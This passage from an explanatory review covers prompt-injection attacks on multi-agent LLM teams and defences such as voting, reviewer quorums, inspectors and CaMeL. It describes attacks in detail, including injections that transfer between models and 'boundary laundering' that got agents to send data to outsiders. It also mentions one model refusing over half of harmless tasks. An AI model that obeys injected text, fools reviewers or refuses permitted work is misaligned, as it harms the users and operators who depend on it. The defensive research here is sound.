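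Until someone tests this, it is safest to assume that in a team built on one model, an injection that reliably fools one agent will fool enough of the others to decide the vote. Voting can still catch occasional mistakes and injections that rarely work.

A team that mixes models is harder to attack, but the transfer results suggest that an attacker can do it efficiently by designing the attack for the most resistant model. Suppose three models follow such an attack 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, in line with the rates for attacks that beat Opus 4.5. Even if the models fail independently, a majority will follow the attack 65% of the time.

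A mixed team can also be less safe than its best member. For example, an attack might never work on Opus 4.5 but work half the time on each of two weaker models. The weaker models would then outvote Opus 4.5 in 25% of cases if they fail independently, and in up to 50% if they fail together. Requiring the most resistant model to approve every payment would prevent this, but that model could then also block genuine payments. Some quorum designs cap the combined votes of related models, but this would not help if the two weaker models came from different families.

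These calculations all assume that the agents vote without reading one another's answers. In a debate, an agent built on a different model can also change its peers' answers, either correcting them or introducing errors.

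## Adding an agent built on a different model

A company could replace one agent in a debating team with an agent built on a different model. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured how much an honest newcomer helps the team and how much a compromised one harms it. The right newcomer helped a great deal, even in a team that already contained an attacker. However, the newcomer in the main tests was much better at the task than most of the agents it joined, and follow-up experiments suggest that its greater skill mattered more than the difference in model.

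### Replacing one agent in three

Each debate had three agents and four rounds of revision. Two agents were honest and ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024. The third was another honest Llama agent, an honest agent on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, or a hostile agent on GPT-OSS-120B. The main test used 262 hard maths problems.

The hostile agent's prompt gave it a plausible wrong answer and told it to defend that answer confidently without checking it. The agent was therefore following its own prompt, not an instruction injected through a document.

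Nilayam and colleagues' main measure is the harmful-revision rate, which is the share of honest agents' answer changes in the first round of revision that end in a wrong answer. It includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so some of these revisions do no new harm. The table shows how the Llama agents revised.

| Third agent | Changed to a right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Harmful-revision rate | Accuracy after the last round |
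|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, Llama | 1.3% of answers | 11.0% of answers | 89% | 41.8% |
| Honest, GPT-OSS | 27.3% | 14.8% | 35% | 71.1% |
| Hostile, GPT-OSS | 4.4% | 39.8% | 90% | 21.8% |

The honest GPT-OSS agent lowered the rate from 89% to 35% by prompting many more corrections, although changes to a wrong answer became slightly more common.

The rate also doesn't reflect most of the hostile agent's damage. It was almost the same with the hostile agent as in the all-Llama team, but changes to a wrong answer were more than three times as common and final accuracy was about half as high. When nearly all revisions are already bad, more bad revisions can hardly raise the rate.

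In a follow-up, *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam and colleagues counted only right answers that turned wrong. In the first round of revision, Llama agents changed 8.8% of their right answers to wrong ones in the all-Llama team, 6.5% in the team with the honest GPT-OSS agent and 30.9% in the team with the hostile one.

### When the team already contains an attacker

The flip rate also shows this kind of damage. Of the questions that every honest agent answered correctly before the debate, it is the share that at least one of them got wrong by the end.

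Nilayam and colleagues tested teams of three agents, one hostile and two honest, all running on the same model. They then replaced one of the honest agents with an honest agent running on GPT-OSS.

| Original model and questions | Flip rate with no attacker | With an attacker | With an attacker and an honest GPT-OSS agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
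| GPT-4.1, science problems (SciBench) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In the Llama team, the attacker more than doubled the flip rate, while the harmful-revision rate fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.2%. Adding the GPT-OSS agent cut the harmful-revision rate to 43.7%. The rate fell less with GPT-4.1, from 72.5% to 55.9% in maths and from 64.4% to 56.4% in science. On the science problems, the added agent reversed most of the rise in the flip rate.

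On the maths problems, the attacker had no overall effect on the GPT-4.1 agents' final accuracy. In 78 cases, an agent's final answer was wrong with the attacker present but right without it, and in another 78 the reverse happened. The attacker sometimes kept an agent from correcting a wrong answer and sometimes from abandoning a correct one.

The Llama result shows that a lying agent doesn't need a better model than its peers to do harm. The follow-up found the same with Google's Gemma-3-12B on 300 questions that take several steps to answer. By the last round, a hostile Gemma agent lowered its honest peers' accuracy by 9.5 percentage points compared with a debate among three honest Gemma agents.

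Nilayam and colleagues also varied how well the attacker argued, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. The flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 10.0% with no clear trend. They caution that wrong answers to maths problems are easy to check, so the result may not hold for more deceptive attacks.

### How likely can the newcomer be to be hostile?

A company may not know whether the new agent is trustworthy. Suppose it is hostile with probability q. The expected harmful-revision rate is then

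(1 − q) × rate with an honest newcomer + q × rate with a hostile newcomer

Call the fall in the rate with an honest newcomer the bonus, and the rise with a hostile one the penalty. The newcomer lowers the expected rate as long as q is below

bonus / (bonus + penalty)

For the Llama team, this is 53.9 / (53.9 + 0.9), or about 98%. The table also shows the formula's result for accuracy after the last round.

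| Original model and newcomer | Bonus | Penalty | Break-even probability | Break-even using final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, hard maths | 53.9 | 0.9 | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, hard maths | 14.8 | 2.1 | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, school maths | 9.1 | 2.8 | 76% | 34% |

A break-even probability of 98% means that adding an agent would be justified even if it were almost certainly hostile. The figure is this high because a hostile newcomer raised the harmful-revision rate by only 0.9 points, and the rise was that small only because the rate was already so high. In final accuracy, an honest newcomer raised the Llama agents' score by 29.3 points and a hostile one lowered it by 20.0, so the break-even probability of hostility is 59%. For the two small models, it is 34%.

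The formula also treats a new error and a missed correction as equally bad. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is lower when errors do more harm. If a new error is ten times as bad as a missed correction, the thresholds based on final accuracy fall to 13% for the Llama team and 5% for the small models. In the accounts department, a fraudulent transfer could easily be more than ten times as bad as a genuine payment that goes out late.

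If an attacker can choose which agent to compromise, q depends partly on how much damage the newcomer could do compared with the other agents. After one exchange, a hostile GPT-OSS agent had lowered the Llama agents' accuracy by about 8 points, compared with less than 2 for a hostile Llama agent, so an attacker who could compromise either would do better to choose GPT-OSS. The formula also assumes that the agent the newcomer replaces could never be hostile. If an attacker might have compromised that agent too, the formula overstates the newcomer's risk.

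### Stronger or only different?

These experiments can't show whether the GPT-OSS agent helped the Llama agents because it was built on a different model or because it was better at maths. Without help from another model, GPT-OSS solved about 80% of the hard problems and Llama about 44%. A Llama agent that reads a better solution may improve regardless of which model wrote it.

Another problem with the attacked teams' flip rates is that GPT-OSS is one of the two honest agents measured after the replacement. The flip rate then covers only questions that both GPT-OSS and Llama initially got right, which may be easier than those Llama got right alone. Some of the fall from 31% to 6% could therefore have happened even if the remaining Llama agent was no harder to mislead.

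The remaining honest Llama agent did become more accurate, though. After one exchange, it and GPT-OSS averaged 76.3%, compared with 40.6% for the two honest Llama agents in the original attacked team. Even if GPT-OSS answered every question correctly, the Llama agent must have scored at least 52.6%. If GPT-OSS scored its usual 80%, the Llama agent scored about 72%.

Separating the effect of an added agent's strength from the effect of its model family requires testing both an agent from a different family that is no stronger than the original agents and a stronger agent from the same family. Nilayam and colleagues tested both in the follow-up, in teams without an attacker. The table shows how much more the original agents improved after one exchange with the added agent than they did in a debate among copies of their own model.

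| Original agents | Newcomer | Newcomer's advantage in accuracy | Extra gain for the original agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | −9.7 points | +1.0 points |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | −4.8 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-72B (same family) | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| Qwen-7B | Gemma-3-12B | +9.1 | +7.9 |
| Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | +21.5 | +16.9 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | +36.0 | +28.2 |

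Weaker newcomers from a different model family added almost nothing, while a stronger one from the same family helped. The Gemma newcomer helped Qwen-7B more than Qwen-72B did, even though its advantage was only slightly larger, so coming from a different family may also help. When the newcomer started with the right answer and a Qwen-7B agent started with a wrong one, the Qwen-7B agent adopted a right answer 62% of the time with Gemma and 52% with Qwen-72B. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this comparison doesn't settle whether a different family helps.

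Nilayam and colleagues call this percentage reception. Multiplying it by the newcomer's advantage gives a rough estimate of the gain. For Llama-70B and GPT-OSS, 71% of 36.0 is 25.6 points, close to the actual 28.2. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the match follows partly from the definitions, because a stronger newcomer usually has the right answer on more of the questions that the others get wrong.

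They also tested a weaker model in a team under attack, which comes closest to testing whether using a different model is enough by itself to protect against an attacker. Qwen-7B, which was about 11 points less accurate on these questions, replaced one of two honest Gemma agents. This time, the researchers measured only the remaining honest Gemma agent. The replacement raised that agent's accuracy by 5 points after one exchange, but by the last round it had lowered it by an estimated 3 points, which could be due to chance. This result, from a single run, gives little reason to expect lasting protection from a weaker model.

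If the stronger model is trustworthy, a company may do better using it alone. GPT-OSS answered about 80% correctly on its first attempt, while the majority answer of GPT-OSS and the two Llama agents was right at most 72.8% of the time. Across nine pairings in which the added model was stronger, a full debate typically used about 60 times as many tokens as asking that model once.

### Other evidence on mixed teams

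Before these experiments, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had proposed mixing models as an "antidote" to the weaknesses of debate, arguing that models with different training could make up for one another's limitations. Larger comparisons without attackers give this idea only limited support. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed teams only occasionally outperformed the best team built on a single model.

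Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 80 three-model teams drawn from 19 small models. Accuracy rose with the strength of the members, from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 93.7% for teams of three strong ones. After controlling for strength, they found no further benefit from including more model families. Debate was slightly less accurate (88.4%) than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models (89.4%).

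Choosing models by how much their results differ can also mean choosing weak ones. One common measure of diversity is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found that this measure correlated almost perfectly with low average accuracy (0.97 to 0.99 on three benchmarks). In every possible three-model team, some member correctly answered a question that the strongest member got wrong, but a majority vote beat the strongest member in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of the teams on the three benchmarks.

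Mixing models still seems to help agents notice mistakes. When most agents in a team started with a wrong answer, the mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues studied reversed it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams built on one model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, found that having one model check another's answers helped more when the two came from different families. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a related model had written it. Tieman and Markou also found a modest benefit from more varied voting teams.

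The evidence therefore favours choosing a model at least as capable as those the existing agents use and, among models of similar capability, preferring one from a different family. A weaker model is unlikely to help just because another company trained it.

### From a lying debater to an injected document

Even that advice comes from tests that used ordinary questions or agents told to lie. Under shared entry, the added agent also reads the injection, and its skill at maths doesn't show whether it will resist one that transfers between models. Under single entry, it starts honest, as it did in the attacked teams, but it may be unable to check the compromised agent's claims.

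In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues studied decisions that are harder to check than a maths answer. Four agents rated how well each of 8,000 invented résumés suited a job, reading one another's scores and reasons over five rounds. Some résumés differed only in the candidate's apparent gender or ethnicity. For two rounds, the researchers added instructions to one agent's system prompt that pushed its scores towards stereotypes.

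The other agents adopted the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instructions. The bias also spread when all four agents ran on different models, whichever of them received the instructions. Again, the attack changed a system prompt instead of hiding text in a document, but the result shows that using different models doesn't necessarily stop one compromised agent from influencing the rest. Removing that agent after the attack is discovered may also be too late, because the others may already have adopted its bias.

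## Agents that screen content or approve actions

In a debate, every agent works on the whole task. A company can instead separate the agents' duties, as human accounts departments do, so that the agent proposing a payment can't approve it. One agent might read the invoice email, another might screen it for hidden instructions, and several more might decide whether a proposed transfer can go ahead. The reviewers don't have to win an argument, but they are also language models, and they usually have to read text an attacker may have written.

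### Screening queries and answers

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two early versions of this idea. In one, a coordinator agent reads each query first and answers suspicious ones with a standard refusal, so they never reach the main model. In the other, a guard agent checks the main model's answer before the user sees it.

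The tests used 55 attacks on two small, older models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. Some attacks were open commands to ignore the rules, while others hid instructions in encoded text or tried to extract secret keys. Protection reduced the number of successful attempts from 10 of 50 to zero in the coordinator test and from 15 of 50 to zero in the guard test.

A plain list of forbidden patterns, with no agents, also cut successful attacks from 30 in 100 to zero. Hossain and colleagues took the patterns from the same collection of attacks they used for testing, which made those attacks easy for the list to catch. Since the agents did no better than the list, the experiment can't show that using agents helped. The researchers say that harmless queries still worked, but they give no false-alarm rate, which matters because a screen that refused everything would also have stopped every attack.

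Hossain and colleagues leave indirect injections and attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Reviewers that correct a faulty agent

A reviewer can also repair another agent's work instead of blocking it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using a team of three agents (an analyst, a coder and a tester) on 164 programming problems. They made the coder faulty either by rewriting its system prompt so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

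They then tested two remedies. An "inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects it. A "challenger" is an addition to each existing agent's prompt that encourages the agent to question what it receives. With no faults and neither remedy, the team of agents solved 76.2% of the problems.

| Extra checking | Coder with a faulty prompt | Errors inserted into messages |
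|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Challenger | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

With both remedies, the team recovered 96.4% of what it had lost to the faulty prompt. This is much better than most of the debate experiments, probably because an agent can check code against the problem it is meant to solve.

The faults were also ordinary mistakes that did not target the reviewer. One of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests how an attacker might do so. In all six agent systems in the study, agents noticed a bug in a piece of code but accepted the same code when it included a comment saying that the bug had been corrected. An invoice could similarly state that the finance director has already confirmed the new account.

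Since the inspector can rewrite every message, an attacker who compromised it could mislead the whole team. In two systems, Huang and colleagues found that faults in the agent giving instructions did more harm than faults in the agent carrying them out, but they didn't test a faulty inspector.

### Majority, unanimity and veto

If the company uses several reviewers, it has to decide how many must approve an action. Suppose five reviewers each examine a proposed payment alone, and their mistakes are independent. Each passes 20% of unsafe payments and blocks 5% of safe ones.

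| Approval needed | Unsafe payments passed | Safe payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any three of the five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Any three, including one with a veto | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Any four | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.03% | 23% |

If all five reviewers must approve a payment, the chance that they all wrongly approve an unsafe one is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A single wrongful rejection is enough to block a safe payment, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

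Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed payments are fraudulent. Requiring a majority to approve each payment would let through about 0.6 of the ten on average and block one genuine payment. Requiring unanimity would stop almost all the fraudulent payments but block 224 genuine ones. Requiring four approvals would block 22 genuine payments and let a fraudulent one through about once in 15 such batches.

A compromised reviewer also affects the rules differently. If an injection makes one of the five reviewers approve everything, requiring a majority lets through 18% of unsafe payments, hardly better than one honest reviewer, while requiring unanimity lets through only 0.16%. If the injection makes that reviewer reject everything, requiring unanimity blocks every payment, while requiring a majority blocks only 1.4% of the safe ones.

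Requiring unanimity works much better when reviewers make independent mistakes. With the earlier mix of strong and weak injections, each reviewer passes 20% of unsafe payments on average, but all five approve 11.8% of them, more than 350 times as many as when their mistakes are independent. Unanimity still lets through fewer unsafe payments than a majority vote, which approves 19.8%.

### A quorum for changes to cloud systems

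*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, by Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge.io, describes a system that combines weighted votes with vetoes to review changes that agents want to make to cloud computing systems. In one example, an agent that needs to free disk space misunderstands the name of a folder of "active" backups and decides to delete it. The folder contains the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files, so an ordinary access check would allow the deletion.

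The system handles a proposed change in six steps:

1. The agent states the exact change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches a signed record of what it read and which tools it used.
2. Software scores the risk of the change.
3. Software picks two, four or seven reviewers, depending on the risk. They have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. The estimated failure correlation between any two of them must stay below a cap, which is stricter for riskier changes.
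4. Each reviewer works alone with a read-only copy of the relevant data and signs its vote. It can't make changes or contact other systems.
5. Software adds up the approvals, weighted by each reviewer's past reliability and confidence. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk. A confident rejection from a reviewer in a critical role acts as a veto.
6. A gate, the only component that can carry out the change, checks the votes and repeats the selection of reviewers to make sure that nobody has swapped them.

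The risk score starts from the most serious aspect of the change, such as how hard it would be to undo, and rises when evidence is missing. With the adjustable settings at their maximum, the formula is

risk = 1 − (1 − most serious aspect) × (1 − uncertainty)

A bank transfer that scores 0.8 for irreversibility and 0.5 for uncertainty would therefore have a risk of 0.9.

The confidence in step 5 comes mainly from the reviewer's record, not from how confident it says it is. This avoids the weakness in CP-WBFT, where one agent could win by claiming to be certain. The gate is ordinary software, so unlike MADBench's orchestrator, it can't obey malicious instructions hidden in text. It guarantees that nothing happens without the required votes and that an agent can't get approval for one change and then make another, but it can't guarantee that the reviewers were right.

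He and Yu tested the system on 370 invented scenarios with a clear answer, 120 of them unsafe, and ran each one five times.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers on one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
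| Full system without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full system with generic role prompts | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The full system approved an unsafe change in about two of 600 runs. Vetoes helped considerably to keep this number low, and they blocked only another half a percent of safe changes. This is far fewer than in the calculation above because only a confident rejection from an agent in a critical role counts as a veto.

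The comparisons exaggerate the benefit of a quorum, though. The 18.5% is the rate for an agent that checks its own proposal, not for one independent reviewer. The reviewers that shared a model all used a compact one, while the full system could also use two leading models, so the 21.0% for the shared-model reviewers could reflect weaker reviewers as well as shared mistakes. The role prompts also seem to matter a lot, since generic ones increased both kinds of error. Telling reviewers what to look for may have helped as much as using different models. He and Yu describe these comparisons as preliminary.

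Median review time ranged from 1.45 seconds with two reviewers to 4.12 seconds with seven. These delays are acceptable for a payment or a database change, but too long for decisions that a system makes many times a second. Each review cost from about half a cent to eight cents.

He and Yu note that an attacker could hide instructions for the reviewers in the proposed change or the attached record. They use fixed data formats, tags around untrusted text and a mix of models to reduce this risk, but report no test of such an attack. Every reviewer reads both the proposal and the record, so instructions hidden in either would reach them all, which is a case of shared entry.

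In a simulation of reviewers that fail together, the system approved 0.8% of unsafe changes when the correlation between reviewers' mistakes was 0.5, and 8.4% when it was 1. The simulation changed only how often those mistakes coincided, but a successful injection would also make each reviewer fail more often.

He and Yu built the system, wrote the scenarios and checked the labels that defined which changes were safe, so the 0.3% is the developers' result on their own test. That test included no financial transactions. The quorum extends their earlier paper, *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), which proposed separating a model's reasoning from the power to act.

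### When agents leave the checking to others

Adding reviewers helps only if they actually check. In their sepsis experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of Claude agents built less safe software than a single agent did. They also tested several ways to make the teams more careful.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Differences between teams and single agents in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap, but the researchers only observed the behaviours, so they can't be sure that these differences caused the gap.

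Ordinary review did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system did not reliably help either. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not eliminate the gap.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked much better. The researchers also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the team's safety score on the sepsis task and on a second task, building a news recommender. The scores are the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

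| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead alone eliminated the gap on the sepsis task but helped little with the recommender, where failure to check explained much less of the problem. Using the lead and the document together was most reliable. The tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so the safety gains meant doing worse on the business goal. For example, catching more sepsis cases meant paying for more treatment.

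An earlier study of 12 tasks, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem. Agents working on a small part of a task overlooked ethical limits on the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

None of these teams faced an attacker, but the same thing could happen in the accounts department, where five reviewers might each assume that another has compared the account number with the supplier register. Giving one agent that job and a veto makes the check more likely to happen, but it also makes it clear to an attacker which agent to fool.

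### Rules at the boundaries between agents

Software can also limit the damage when a reviewer is fooled. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) added four protections to a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Agents signed their messages, a filter checked the text they exchanged, each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitor looked for unusual communication patterns. Paul and Nandy report that together these protections reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, their published rates for the four kinds of attack average 3.2% when weighted in the same way as the 31.2% figure.

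Restricting each agent's tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside its role. With this restriction, an agent that reads email in the accounts department could never make a transfer, whatever instructions the email contained. Paul and Nandy report that signing messages cut attacks through agents' messages from 31% to 2.8%. This effect is harder to explain, because a compromised agent can still sign its messages. The signed messages also recorded where their content came from, which may have helped. Paul and Nandy tested a fixed set of attacks and expect adaptive attackers to do better.

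The strongest guarantee against injected instructions comes from never letting untrusted text act as an instruction. CaMeL, a protection for single agents, does this with two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "open the email, find the amount and due date, enter them in the ledger". A second model, which has no tools, extracts the amount and date from the email. Text hidden in the email can't add a money transfer to the program, because the planning model never receives the email.

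Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether a team is safe if CaMeL protects each agent separately. In the teams they studied, an orchestrator gives tasks to specialised agents, which treat it as their user. On average across five models, injections succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with each agent protected.

Every remaining attack crossed a boundary between agents. In one task, the user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites over Slack. The websites contained a hidden request to send a link to a third person. The orchestrator's planning model never received that text, but its program pasted a page's content into the instruction for the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planning model treated the instruction as a request from its user and sent the link.

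Untrusted data can become a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They designed an attack of this kind that got a team of agents built on GPT-5.2 to email job applicants' details to an outsider. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team with at least two agents and a source of untrusted data is vulnerable, because some request will always lead one agent to read the data and include it in an instruction to another.

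Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction might be "send the attached text to the attached recipient", while the text and the recipient's name travel separately as data that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The software that runs the programs blocks any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. It also records where each piece of data came from as it moves through the team. No attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL.

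### Fewer completed tasks

This protection makes agents less useful. The table shows task completion when there was no attack, first without CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent, and then with Multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% → 0% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
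| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0% → 0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before it saw any data. If an invoice gives the due date as "see contract", an ordinary agent can open the contract, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that possibility. Stronger models planned better, and CaMeL reduced their task completion less. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the security test. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

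Moving from separate protection to Multi-CaMeL prevented few additional attacks in this benchmark. Each model faced 949 attacks, so the remaining success rates of 0.5% and 0.4% amount to about nine successful attacks, all against two older models. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, and Multi-CaMeL reduced its task completion rate by about 21 percentage points. But the attacks were a standard set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not withstand stronger ones. The stronger argument for Multi-CaMeL is its guarantee against boundary laundering, which doesn't depend on how well a model recognises an attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers, found no tested defence that was highly trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

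The guarantee covers which actions a team can take, not whether the data is correct. Hidden text could still make the second model return $42,000 instead of $4,200, and the program would enter the wrong amount in the ledger. If the user had asked the team to pay the invoice, the program might take the account number from the email and pay the attacker. The software tracks where data comes from, so a company could have it enforce a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed Multi-CaMeL to support such rules but tested it without any.

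The current software can also miss indirect influence. If a program changes a value because of something in an email, without copying any text from it, the software may treat the value as trusted.

Multi-CaMeL would be hard to apply to a debate. It relies on an orchestrator giving instructions to the other agents, whereas debaters exchange arguments as equals. Those arguments consist largely of what the debaters have read in emails and documents. If the software kept all of that text from the agents' planning models, a peer's objection could no longer prompt an agent to change its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave teams without a clear hierarchy to future work.
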